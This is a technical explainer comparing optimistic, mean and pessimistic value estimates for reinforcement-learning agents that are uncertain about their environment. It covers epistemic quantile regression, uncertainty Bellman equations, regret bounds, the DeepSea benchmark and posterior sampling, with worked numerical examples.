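# Optimistic versus pessimistic value estimates under model uncertainty in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

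## Values, model uncertainty and sparse rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as a car's position and speed, and takes an action, such as pushing the car left or right. The environment then produces a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over the long run.

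To make "the long run" precise, researchers add up the rewards of a whole run, shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return of the run is then R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the first reward, R₁ the second, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps adds only about 0.37. The same policy can earn different returns on different runs, because the environment may respond randomly and the policy may pick actions at random. The value of a policy in a given state is the expected return from that state onwards, averaged over this randomness. It depends on both the policy and the environment's transition probabilities, meaning how likely each next state is after each action. An agent that does not know those probabilities has a range of candidate values instead of a single known one.

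Many current algorithms learn with a critic and an actor. The critic estimates how good each action is in each state, and the actor, which is the policy itself, shifts towards the actions that the critic scores highly. The critic learns by moving its estimate for the current step towards the reward just received plus γ times its own estimate for the next step, so a reward at the goal gradually raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. The textbook *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in an extract published by InformIT, says the main motivation for this scheme is that a critic can turn a reward of +1 that comes only on success into a signal at every step. However, the agent has to find the reward before the critic can spread it backwards. The designer must also decide which value from the range of candidates the critic should supply, because the actor follows the critic's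 scores.

### Uncertainty about the environment

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model, a function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. It can then train its actor and critic on simulated experience, with or without real experience. Early in training, the agent has little data, so many different models fit it.

Bayesian methods keep track of all these models at once. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and updates it by Bayes' rule into a posterior as data arrive. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) surveys methods that place the prior on the parameters of the environment and others that place it directly on the value function or the policy. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues,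 2023) places it on the environment. Repeatedly drawing an environment from the posterior and computing the policy's value there gives samples from the value distribution, which is the spread of possible values that comes from not knowing the environment. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the true transition probabilities and the value distribution narrows towards a single point.

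This posterior has an exact formula for an environment with a small table of states, but for a simulated robot it has to be approximated with an ensemble. Luis and colleagues train five neural networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve over the next state and reward. The variance within one network's prediction represents randomness in the environment, while the differences between networks represent ignorance about it. The five predictions converge where data are plentiful and can differ elsewhere because each network extrapolates in its own way. Five networks only crudely approximate a probability distribution over every possible environment, especially in regions with no data. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) argues more broadly that many Bayesian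 approaches combine unrealistic modelling assumptions with approximate inference, which makes the reliability of their uncertainty estimates doubtful.

### The value distribution and the return distribution

Two easily confused kinds of uncertainty make the future hard to predict. A return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment or the policy that more data cannot remove. A value distribution describes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data about the environment and can be removed by collecting more.

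If an action leads to a reward of 1 with probability X and to no reward otherwise, and the run then ends, the return is either 0 or 1. The action's value is the expected return, X.

Suppose the action is a coin toss that the agent has watched thousands of times, so it knows that X = 0.5. The return distribution puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1, while the value distribution is a single point at 0.5. Now suppose the action is pushing a door that is either permanently locked or permanently open, with X = 0 if it is locked and X = 1 if it is open, and the agent considers both equally likely. The return never varies in either environment, but the value distribution puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1. An agent that pools the two kinds of uncertainty cannot distinguish the coin from the door, because it predicts a reward of 1 half the time, with a variance of 0.25, for both. It would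 therefore miss that pushing the door once reveals X, while tossing the coin again teaches it nothing.

This is why only epistemic uncertainty is worth exploring. In a companion paper, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) point out that an estimate that combines both kinds of uncertainty may draw the agent to regions of high uncertainty where there is little to learn. Aleatoric uncertainty can still matter to a decision. For example, a doctor may reasonably prefer a treatment with less variable results.

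Most cases lie between the coin and the door. In one illustration, Luis and colleagues draw an uncertain transition probability, X, from a bell curve centred on 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If X is used in the one-step gamble above, the variance of the pooled forecast is the average of X(1 − X), which is 0.23 and reflects luck, plus the variance of X, which is 0.01 and reflects ignorance. Exploration cannot reduce the part due to luck, which is nearly all of the total.

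The phrase "upper quantile" is ambiguous here because it can refer to the distribution of values or of returns. The quantile at level τ is the number below which a share τ of a distribution lies, so 0.5 gives the median. For this gamble, the 0.9 quantile is about 0.53 for the value distribution but 1 for the return distribution, since the action succeeds more than a tenth of the time. With more data, the value quantile converges on the true X, while the return quantile stays at 1. Training on a high quantile of values therefore produces optimism about the unknown that fades with experience, whereas the preference for gambles produced by training on a high quantile of returns persists.

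*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) separates attitudes to luck from attitudes to uncertainty about the environment. Its agent aims at a chosen quantile of its total reward and plans in the most favourable environment that the data still allow, so it can be cautious about luck and optimistic about the environment at the same time. Despite its title, *Value Flows* (2025) estimates distributions of returns. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) explains that the variance of a distribution learned in this way converges on aleatoric uncertainty, and uses disagreement within an ensemble to measure epistemic uncertainty.

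### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and action costs

A dense reward varies with progress at most steps. If a simulated robot earns reward in proportion to its running speed, even a stumble forward gives it some information about what to do next. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere and nonzero only at or near success. A robot that earns 1 for reaching a target and 0 otherwise may act for thousands of steps without learning that any action is better than another.

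Most practical algorithms explore by adding a little randomness to each action separately. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* that this randomness cannot sustain coherent exploration over long stretches, and that the time needed to find a reward may grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if success requires twenty correct choices in a row between two actions, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

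An action cost is a penalty that grows with the size of the action. Luis and colleagues use ρ(a₁² + a₂² + …), where a₁, a₂, … are the components of the action (the force at each joint, for example) and ρ scales the penalty. Such penalties matter for machines with limited energy. They can also accompany a sparse reward. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car receives a small penalty for each push and a large reward once it has climbed far enough up a hill. Until the car first gets there, the penalty is the agent's only feedback.

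### Five models and an untried action

Suppose an agent has an ensemble of five models and considers an action it has never tried. Four models predict a value of 0. The fifth predicts a value of 1 because, in that model, the action leads to a sparse reward. For comparison, suppose the five predictions for an action in a dense-reward task are 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.2. The actor could train on any of the following summaries of the predictions.

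| Summary of the five predictions | Sparse case | Dense case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.2 | 9.86 |
| Median (τ = 0.5) | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 10 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.6 | 10.14 |
| 0.9 quantile | 1 | 10.2 |

The mean objective trains on the mean of the predictions. An optimistic objective uses an upper quantile, or the mean plus λ times the standard deviation, with λ positive. A pessimistic objective uses a lower quantile, the minimum of the predictions, or the same sum with a negative λ. The table uses λ = 1 and λ = −1.

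In the sparse case, the choice of objective determines what the agent does. Suppose a familiar action has a known value of 0.3. The agent tries the new action under either optimistic objective in the table, but stays with the familiar one under the mean. If the familiar action is worth only 0.1, the mean also favours the new action, but the median does not. The median is 0 with or without the fifth model, and stays 0 until three of the five models predict the reward. When few models predict a reward, the median is therefore more cautious than the mean, even though both sound like neutral choices. Even the 0.7 quantile, which is nominally optimistic, is 0 here. This difference affects how to interpret the experiments of Luis and colleagues, who measure optimism against the mean in some tests and against the median in others.

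Under the simplifying assumptions of Luis and colleagues, chiefly that transition probabilities are independent of one another and that no state recurs within a run, the mean of the value distribution equals the value in a single averaged environment. An uncertain action with a mean value of 0.2 is therefore rated the same as an action known to succeed one time in five. The mean objective leaves out the benefit of learning from the uncertain action, where one trial might settle which model is right.

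The pessimistic value of −0.2 is lower than all five predictions. The objective subtracts the standard deviation, which treats spread above and below the mean alike, so the estimate falls even though all of the spread comes from one high prediction. Using the minimum of the predictions would give 0.

In the dense case, the choice of summary matters very little. The new action ranks above a familiar alternative worth 9.5 and below one worth 10.5 under every summary in the table. The ranking depends on the summary only if the alternative is worth between 9.86 and 10.2, and then a wrong choice loses little value. These numbers were chosen to make the contrast clear. Predictions of a dense reward can also differ widely between models, especially early in training, and the choice of summary matters when those differences are large relative to the differences in value between actions. A sparse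 reward doesn't guarantee useful differences between predictions either. If all five models predict 0, every summary is 0, and no choice of λ or τ will direct the agent towards the goal.

When an agent is unsure how its environment works, its policy can be trained on different parts of the value distribution. An optimistic policy acts on high estimates, even if only one model predicts a reward. If that model is right, the agent finds a reward it would otherwise have missed, and if it is wrong, the attempt produces data that correct it. The case for pessimism is strongest where no such correction can happen, as in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without further interaction and a mistaken prediction of reward stays in the critic. A third option is to mix the two approaches or adjust the degree of optimism or pessimism. Luis and colleagues use one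 algorithm for both settings, with a positive λ (optimism) for exploration and a negative λ (pessimism) for offline learning. Diaz-Bone and colleagues train one actor on the mean value and another on an optimistic value, and let the optimistic actor gather all the data.

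## How a value distribution is learned and used to train a policy

Sampling a value distribution by drawing environments from the posterior is slow because each draw requires solving the sampled environment, and the results become outdated as soon as the policy changes. Luis and colleagues developed two faster methods. Epistemic quantile-regression (EQR) learns quantiles of the value distribution, while an uncertainty Bellman equation gives only its variance. Their versions for simulated robots, EQR-SAC and QU-SAC respectively, build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that gives the actor a bonus for keeping its actions random.

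### A Bellman equation for value distributions

In a known environment, the value of a policy obeys the Bellman equation:

v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s) v(s′)

Here r(s) is the expected reward in state s, p(s′|s) is the probability that the policy leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted average of the values that may follow. For an agent that does not know its environment, the transition probabilities and the values are both random quantities, written here in capitals:

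V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

This equation holds exactly in each candidate environment. But P(s′|s) and V(s′) may be correlated across candidates, in which case their separate distributions do not determine the distribution of V(s).

Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step and keeps running after each step with probability X, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the value of a running machine is 1/(1 − 0.9X), which is 1.8 or 5.3, for an average of 3.5. Using the average X of 0.7 instead gives only 2.7, because this treats the chance of continuing and the value of continuing as unrelated, when both are higher in the environment where X is 0.9.

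Luis and colleagues assume that the unknown transition probabilities of different state–action pairs are independent of one another, that no state recurs within a run, and that every run reaches a terminal state after a finite number of steps. Under these assumptions, the probability of reaching a next state is independent of the value of that state.

Most control tasks break the second assumption because they revisit states, as a swinging pendulum does. Luis Goncalves (2025), in *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a standard workaround called unrolling, which makes a separate copy of each state for each time step and ends the run after a fixed number of steps. Practitioners rarely do this, and it does not correct the estimate in the machine example. All the copies share the same unknown X, so a calculation that treats them as independent still gives about 2.7.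 Neural-network models also break the first assumption, because data about one state change the network's predictions for others. For simulated robots, then, the theory can guide the design of an algorithm but does not guarantee its output.

Where the assumptions hold, the value distribution of a state follows from those of its successors. The calculation draws an environment from the posterior, averages the successors' values using that environment's transition probabilities, multiplies the average by γ and adds the reward. Repeating this for many draws gives the value distribution at s. Averaging removes the spread due to luck. If the calculation picked one successor at random instead, a coin with a known probability of 0.5 would get a spread from 0 to 1, which is its return distribution, not its value distribution. Luis and colleagues print a state-by-state form of their equation that,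 read literally, has this flaw because it mixes the successors' distributions, but their algorithm correctly averages the values.

Their main theorem says that repeating this operation leads to the right answer from any starting guess, as long as the guess is bounded. To measure the distance between two distributions, they compare quantiles: in the simplest version, the distance is the average gap between the two distributions' quantiles at the same level. Let d be the largest such distance over all states, and let T stand for one application of the operation to every state. Then for any two guesses μ and μ′:

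d(Tμ, Tμ′) ≤ γ d(μ, μ′)

T adds the same rewards to both distributions, so they cancel in the comparison. Averaging over successors cannot enlarge the largest gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, which makes T a contraction. After k rounds, the remaining error is at most γᵏ times the initial error, so with γ = 0.99 the bound falls below 1% of the initial error after 459 rounds. The theorem also implies that T leaves only one distribution unchanged, the true value distribution.

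### Learning the quantiles

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so EQR stores m numbers for each state, q₁ to qₘ, each representing an equal share of the distribution. The best quantile levels for these numbers are the midpoints of the shares, (2i − 1)/2m for the i-th number. With m = 5, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. EQR uses this representation for distributions of values. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Dabney and colleagues, who used it for distributions of returns. It is now a standard tool for return distributions, although its statistical theory remains underdeveloped.

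To learn the quantile at level τ, EQR compares its current estimate q with a sampled value v and makes a small correction:

q ← q + η (τ − 1[v < q])

The bracket equals 1 if the sample falls below the estimate and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. For τ = 0.9, a sample above the estimate raises it by 0.9η, and a sample below lowers it by 0.1η. These changes cancel on average when nine in ten samples fall below the estimate, which is then the 0.9 quantile.

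The samples come from the Bellman equation. EQR draws one environment from the posterior and uses its transition probabilities to compute the target r(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s) qⱼ(s′) for each j from 1 to m. It then corrects every quantile at s using the average over the m targets, and repeats with a new draw. This takes much less computation than solving each drawn environment, but it introduces bias because the targets depend on the algorithm's own unfinished estimates. In small test environments, the learned quantiles settled close to the true ones when the assumptions held, but became less accurate as the link between transitions and values grew stronger.

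EQR's target uses the same index j at every successor, so it pairs a high value at one successor with high values at all the others. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to one of two rooms, and each room has a door that is independently worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true value of the state is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and a standard deviation of 0.35. EQR pairs good doors with good and bad with bad, which leaves only 0 and 1 and raises the standard deviation to 0.5. This pairing is accurate when only one successor's value is uncertain or when all the successors' values rise and fall together. Otherwise it overstates the uncertainty and makes an optimistic policy more optimistic than intended.

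### EQR-SAC: from quantiles to a policy

EQR-SAC replaces the table of states with neural networks and the posterior with an ensemble of five models. The agent first gathers 5,000 steps of experience. It then retrains the models every 250 steps and uses them to generate simulated runs, each five steps long and starting from a state the agent has visited. Each run uses a single model, so all its steps come from the same candidate environment. After every real step, the algorithm makes ten updates to the critic and the actor using the simulated data.

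In the main benchmark, the critic outputs 51 quantiles for each state–action pair. To train it, every model predicts several next states s′ and the policy picks several actions a′ in each. The target for the j-th quantile, computed separately for each model, is:

targetⱼ = r + γ × average of [qⱼ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

Here π(a′|s′) is the probability (for continuous actions, the density) that the policy gives to the action. The last term is SAC's bonus for randomness, and α sets its size. The critic then minimises a loss that compares every target with every quantile estimate:

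loss = Σᵢ average over j and models of ρᵢ(targetⱼ − qᵢ(s, a))

The function ρᵢ penalises each error by its size, multiplied by τᵢ when the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τᵢ when it is below. This produces the same balance as the tabular update rule.

For errors smaller than 1, EQR-SAC uses half the squared error instead of the absolute error, to make training smoother. On tasks with small values, this makes the outputs differ from the true quantiles. For a door that is worth 0 or 1 with equal chance, the output at level 0.9 settles at 0.9, whereas the true 0.9 quantile is 1. The outputs come close to true quantiles only when the values differ by much more than 1.

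Like the sum over successors in the Bellman equation, the average inside the target removes variation due to chance while keeping uncertainty about the model. By default, each model supplies five next states and the policy supplies five actions in each, so the average covers 25 pairs. This removes much of the randomness, but not all of it. In the coin example, the toss might lead to a state worth either 0 or 1. With a single sample per target, the 0.9 quantile would then be 1, just as for the return distribution. With an average over five next states it is 0.8, and it approaches the correct 0.5 only with very many samples. The remaining randomness matters less in nearly deterministic environments, such as many robot simulations.

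The actor adjusts the policy to maximise the following quantity, averaged over simulated states and over the policy's own actions:

f(q(s, a)) − α log π(a|s)

The function f turns the 51 quantiles into a single score, and it alone determines how optimistic or pessimistic the objective is. Luis and colleagues mainly compare two choices of f, the average of the quantiles (the mean objective) and that average plus one standard deviation (an optimistic objective). In a third variant, f is the quantile closest to a chosen level τ. Any differentiable function would work, including the average of the worst tenth of the distribution for a cautious agent. This flexibility is the main advantage of learning a whole distribution instead of its variance.

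The policy trained this way also collects the real data, and the critic estimates that policy's value. An optimistic EQR-SAC agent therefore estimates how well an optimistic explorer would do, rather than how well the best available policy would do. Diaz-Bone and colleagues use a critic for the mean value that evaluates a separate actor, which exploits current knowledge, because evaluating the explorer would distort the estimate.

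### The uncertainty Bellman equation

An agent that only needs a mean and a standard deviation can skip the quantiles and learn the variance of the value directly. This variance, U(s), obeys its own recursion, which Luis and colleagues derive under the assumptions of independent transitions and no repeated states:

U(s) = γ² u(s) + γ² Σ p̄(s′|s) U(s′)

The term u(s) is the local uncertainty contributed by the current step. The sum passes back the uncertainty of later states, weighted by p̄(s′|s), the transition probability averaged over all candidate environments. This is an ordinary Bellman equation with uncertainty in place of reward, so existing methods for computing values can solve it. The reward does not appear because the theory treats it as known. If the agent has to learn the reward too, the equation gains an extra term for the variance of the reward.

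The variance is discounted by γ² because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². *Mind Dreamer* (2026), which uses a related recursion, derives the same factor by treating a run as a series of independent shocks. The shock at step t has weight γᵗ in the total, so its variance has weight γ²ᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a variance a hundred steps away shrinks to 13% of its size, and its square root, the standard deviation, shrinks to 37%, as a reward at that distance would. An exploration bonus based on the standard deviation therefore propagates as far back as the reward it competes with.

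Earlier versions of the equation, by O'Donoghue and colleagues in 2018 and Zhou and colleagues in 2020, had the same form but gave only an upper bound on the variance. The tighter of the two, by Zhou and colleagues, defines the local uncertainty as

w(s) = variance over environments of Σ P(s′|s) V̄(s′)

where V̄(s′) is the mean value of the next state. In words, w(s) measures how much the expected next value would vary because of the unknown transition probabilities alone, if the value of every next state were fixed at its mean.

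A toy example from Luis and colleagues shows where this goes wrong. It has two unknown probabilities, δ (0.7 or 0.6) and β (0.5 or 0.4), with all four combinations equally likely. Their numbers match an undiscounted task in which a reward of 100 arrives only if two steps succeed, the first with probability δ and the second with probability β. After the first success, the value is 50 or 40, with a variance of 25. At the start, it is 35, 30, 28 or 24, with a variance of 15.7.

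The older equation adds two parts. The first comes from the uncertainty about δ: its standard deviation of 0.05 is multiplied by the mean next value of 45 and squared, giving about 5.1. The second is the uncertainty passed back from the second step, which is 25 times the average δ of 0.65, or 16.25. The total is 21.3, about 36% too high.

The mistake is in the second part. If the first step succeeds with probability δ, then raising the next value by 1 raises the starting value by δ, so the next state's variance should have weight δ², which averages 0.425. With that weight, the second part falls to 10.6 and the total to the correct 15.7. In effect, the older equation leaves out the fact that an uncertain later value affects only the runs that reach it. The error disappears if transitions and policy are deterministic, because δ is then 0 or 1, so δ² equals δ.

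Luis and colleagues leave the propagation as it was and put the correction into the local term:

u(s) = w(s) − g(s)

The gap g(s) measures how much errors in the next values vary across the possible successors. In each candidate environment, a successor's value may differ from its mean across environments. The gap is the variance of that difference over the successors, averaged over environments. Because it is never negative, the older equation never underestimates the variance. In the example, g is 5.6 at the starting state, so the local uncertainty is −0.6. This negative term corrects the 16.25 that the recursion passes back, and the total remains positive.

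The percentage is a less clear guide to how much this matters for a policy. The actor uses the standard deviation, which is only 17% too high in the example, so the mean plus one standard deviation is 33.9 instead of 33.2. Such errors accumulate in longer tasks with random transitions because each step adds another.

When the assumptions fail, negative local terms can make the computed variance negative. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), which gave the first account of the exact equation, handles this by replacing negative local terms with zero in environments where states can recur. The result lies between the exact variance and the older bound. In the toy example, it would be 16.25, which is 4% above the true variance.

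### QU-SAC: a network for the variance

For continuous control, Luis and colleagues first trained a neural network to solve the uncertainty Bellman equation, using a sampled estimate of the theory's local uncertainty term. On sparse-reward tasks, they had to add a penalty to keep the network from collapsing. In their later algorithm, QU-SAC, they stopped using the theory's local uncertainty term because it was often too small to train on, around 0.001 in many environments.

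The prescribed term is computed from the average of the critics. Suppose one critic's estimates rise from 0 to 10 across a region while another's fall from 10 to 0. Their average is 5 everywhere. Even if the models disagree about where in that region an action leads, the average value is 5 at each predicted state, so the estimated local uncertainty is zero although the critics disagree strongly.

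QU-SAC keeps five critics, each trained on simulated runs from its own model. Luis and colleagues replace the prescribed term with a proxy: the variance of the five critics' estimates for the current state and action. This needs no further predictions from the models. A separate network U then learns to match the target

γ² × variance of the critics at (s, a) + γ² U(s′, a′)

Its final layer allows only non-negative outputs, and a logarithmic transformation compresses large targets so that training stays stable.

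The proxy counts some uncertainty more than once. Each critic estimates the whole discounted sum of future rewards, so the disagreement between critics is already an estimate of the long-run variance, and the network then adds up that estimate over all later steps. If the critics disagreed equally everywhere and γ were 0.99, the network would settle at 49 times their variance, or 7 times their standard deviation. Luis and colleagues call this version an upper bound and defend it on the practical grounds that it gives a stronger exploration signal when the critics hardly disagree. They also test a simpler variant that skips the network and uses the critics' disagreement directly. The same λ has a very different effect in the two versions. In the constant case above, λ = 1 with the network is equivalent to λ = 7 without it.

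The actor maximises

Q̄(s, a) + λ √U(s, a) − α log π(a|s)

where Q̄ is the average of the five critics. Luis and colleagues set λ to 1 for exploration and to −1 for offline learning, where they also train on an even mix of simulated data and the fixed dataset. One trap for readers is that the paper on EQR-SAC also includes a competitor called QU-SAC, but that version trains only on the average of the critics, with no uncertainty term at all. Its scores say nothing about optimism.

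Diaz-Bone and colleagues still describe uncertainty estimates for deep value functions as brittle. Their own method uses no model of the environment. It starts with a fixed random function and trains a second network to cancel that function wherever the agent has data. The remainder serves as the local uncertainty, which a third network sums over future steps. A separate critic learns the task reward, because in a combined critic the random function added noise to the reward signal. Like the uncertainty Bellman equation, the method separates local uncertainty from its propagation, but it sums magnitudes with discount γ, whereas the equation sums variances with discount γ². If local uncertainty is equal at every step and γ = 0.99, adding magnitudes gives 100 times the local figure. Adding variances and then taking the square root gives about 7 times, because independent errors partly cancel.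 A coefficient tuned for one scheme therefore cannot be reused for the other.

### Converting between τ and λ

EQR-SAC can represent optimism as a quantile level τ, while QU-SAC represents it as a coefficient λ. If the value distribution is Gaussian, the two are interchangeable because λ is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the quantile at level τ.

| Coefficient λ | Equivalent level τ for a Gaussian |
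|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 1.2 | 0.88 |

Luis and colleagues test target quantile levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with 21 quantiles, whose closest midpoints are 0.5, 0.69 and 0.88. For a Gaussian, the last two midpoints lie about 0.5 and 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the objective that adds one standard deviation to the mean falls between them.

The conversion fails for skewed distributions, which sparse rewards tend to produce. For example, an action might have a value of 1 in some share of the candidate environments and 0 in the rest.

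| Share predicting 1 | Mean | Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.69 quantile | 0.88 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

Neither form of optimism consistently gives the higher estimate. When 1% of environments predict the reward, an agent trained on the mean plus one standard deviation prefers the new action to a familiar one worth 0.05, but an agent trained on the 0.88 quantile does not. When 20% predict it and the familiar action is worth 0.8, only the agent trained on the quantile prefers the new action. In the last row, the mean plus one standard deviation exceeds every prediction in the distribution. Raising the possible reward from 1 to 100 multiplies the mean plus one standard deviation by 100 in every row, but a quantile that was 0 stays at 0.

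If the distribution's shape is unknown, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at least half of the distribution lies below the mean plus one standard deviation. That fraction is 0.84 for a Gaussian, but in general it can be anything from 0.5 to 1. Luis and colleagues report that the distribution EQR-SAC learned in Mountain Car was wide and heavy-tailed early in training, when the agent had rarely reached the goal. The Gaussian conversion is therefore least reliable at this stage, when exploration matters most.

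When one model in five predicts the reward (the 20% row), raising the quantile from 0.69 to 0.88 increases the estimate from 0 to 1. The supposedly equivalent change in λ, from 0.5 to 1.2, increases it only from 0.4 to about 0.7.

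## The case for optimism

The main argument for optimism is that acting on an overestimate produces the data that corrects it. An optimistic agent scores each action with a high but still plausible estimate of its value and takes the highest-scoring one. If that action is nearly as good as the best one, the agent has lost little. If it isn't, the estimate was too high, and the result will lower it. Osband and Van Roy (2016) state this argument in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* before criticising existing optimistic algorithms. They add that an optimistic agent saves time by skipping actions that can yield neither high value nor useful data.

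An underestimate may never be corrected. In the earlier five-model example, an agent trained on the mean estimate of 0.2 keeps choosing the familiar action worth 0.3, so it never collects the data that would change the estimate. If the fifth model is right and the untried action is worth 1, this agent loses 0.7 in every run. An optimistic agent that tries the action and gets no reward loses 0.3, but only in that one run.

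### Regret

Researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Let V* be the value of the best policy and Vₖ the true value of the policy that the agent follows in episode k, where an episode is one run from start to finish. The regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K)

An agent that keeps earning a return of 0.3 when 1 is available has linear regret, because it loses 0.7 in every episode. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, so the average loss per episode approaches zero.

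Many bounds for optimistic algorithms grow as √K, and a choice between two actions shows why. Suppose the agent knows the value of the better action. It adds a bonus of 1/√n to its estimate for the other action, which it has tried n times, because the error of an average shrinks at about that rate. If the other action is worse by Δ, the agent drops it once the bonus falls below Δ. That takes about 1/Δ² tries, for a total regret of about 1/Δ. Smaller gaps take longer to detect, but the regret over K episodes can't exceed KΔ. These two limits are equal at Δ = 1/√K, where the regret is about √K. With 10,000 episodes, regret is largest at a gap of 0.01, where it is about 100, or 0.01 per episode.

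For environments with many steps, the standard proof splits the loss in each episode into two parts, where Ṽₖ is the agent's optimistic estimate for the policy it chose:

V* − Vₖ = (V* − Ṽₖ) + (Ṽₖ − Vₖ)

If the estimates are optimistic, the first bracket is zero or negative, so the loss is at most the second bracket. The second bracket is how much the agent overestimated its own policy, and it shrinks as the agent gathers data about the states the policy visits.

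A regret bound limits total loss but not the harm from any one mistake. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, considers regret well suited to settings that tolerate occasional errors. A clinical trial, by contrast, cannot give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges.

### DeepSea

A test environment called DeepSea shows how much an agent can gain by exploring deliberately. The agent starts in the top-left corner of an L × L grid, and at each step it drops one row and chooses to move left or right. In the version that Luis and colleagues use, a step left gives no reward, a step right gives −0.01/L, and reaching the bottom-right corner gives 1. The best policy always goes right, for a total reward of 0.99. After a single step left, the agent can no longer reach that corner in the same episode.

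| | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that random moves reach the corner, about 2⁻ᴸ | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Chance of at least one success in 1,000 random episodes | 62% | less than 1 in a trillion |
| Most episodes that a simple optimist needs, L(L + 1) | 110 | 2,550 |

The optimistic agent in the last row uses the fact that its moves have fixed results and treats any untried action as a possible route to the reward. Until it finds the reward, it tries at least one new action in every episode. It can reach L(L + 1)/2 cells, with two actions in each, so it has tried every action after at most L(L + 1) episodes. An agent that learns only from the rewards it has received does worse than random, because the penalty for each step right makes it go left more often. If its probability of going right falls from 0.5 to 0.4, its chance of success at L = 10 drops to about 1 in 9,500.

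### Bonuses that overshoot

Osband and Van Roy accept the argument for optimism but object to how most algorithms apply it. They mainly criticise UCRL2, an algorithm that computes a range of plausible rewards and transition probabilities separately for each state and action. It then plans as if all of them took their most favourable plausible values at once.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of 100 states, and the agent's estimate for each state has an independent standard error of 0.1. The action's value is the average over the 100 states, and its standard error is only 0.01 because most of the errors cancel. An algorithm that adds 0.1 to every state before averaging raises the action's estimate by 0.1, ten times its standard error. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of states. Similarly, if each of 100 successive steps has an independent standard error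 of 0.1, the separate bonuses add up to 10, while the standard error of the total is 1. An agent with inflated estimates wastes episodes on actions that a more accurate range would have ruled out. Osband and Van Roy expect that researchers could define tighter ranges by treating the errors jointly, but argue that planning with them would probably take too much computation.

They favour posterior sampling, which explores without any bonus. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses the version known as PSRL. At the start of each episode, the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, works out the best policy for that environment and follows it until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior with what it has seen. The agent therefore picks each policy with the probability that the policy is optimal. In the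 five-model example, it tries the new action in about one episode out of five until a trial shows whether the fifth model is right. Keeping the same environment for a whole episode matters in DeepSea because a draw that places a reward in the far corner then sends the agent right at every step.

The proof of PSRL's guarantee is nearly the same as the proof for optimism. The drawn environment and the true one have the same probability distribution given the data so far, so their optimal values are equal on average. The first bracket of the split above is therefore zero on average, which is sufficient for the proof. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) had already used this link to convert bounds for optimistic algorithms into bounds for posterior sampling.

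Osband and Van Roy compared PSRL and UCRL2 on a chain of N states with N steps per episode, where only always going right earns anything on average. They varied N from 2 to 100, with ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes. PSRL found the best policy in every run and was orders of magnitude faster than UCRL2. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, while UCRL2's grew roughly as N⁵, so doubling the chain's length multiplied learning time by about 8 for PSRL and 32 for UCRL2.

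### Tighter estimates as a reply

Optimists respond by estimating the value's uncertainty directly instead of adding up separate bonuses. The uncertainty Bellman equation does this by passing variances back from each step to the one before it. Over 100 steps with a standard error of 0.1 each, it gives the correct total standard deviation of 1.

In the harder example, with 100 possible next states, the exact equation of Luis and colleagues gives a different result from the earlier bound by Zhou and colleagues. Both pass back the average variance of the next states, which is 0.01. The earlier bound adds nothing to this and gives a standard deviation of 0.1, the same overestimate as separate bonuses. The exact equation adds a local term of −0.0099, which leaves a variance of 0.0001 and the correct standard deviation of 0.01. Where states can recur, however, Luis and colleagues replace negative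 local terms with zero, which returns the estimate to 0.1.

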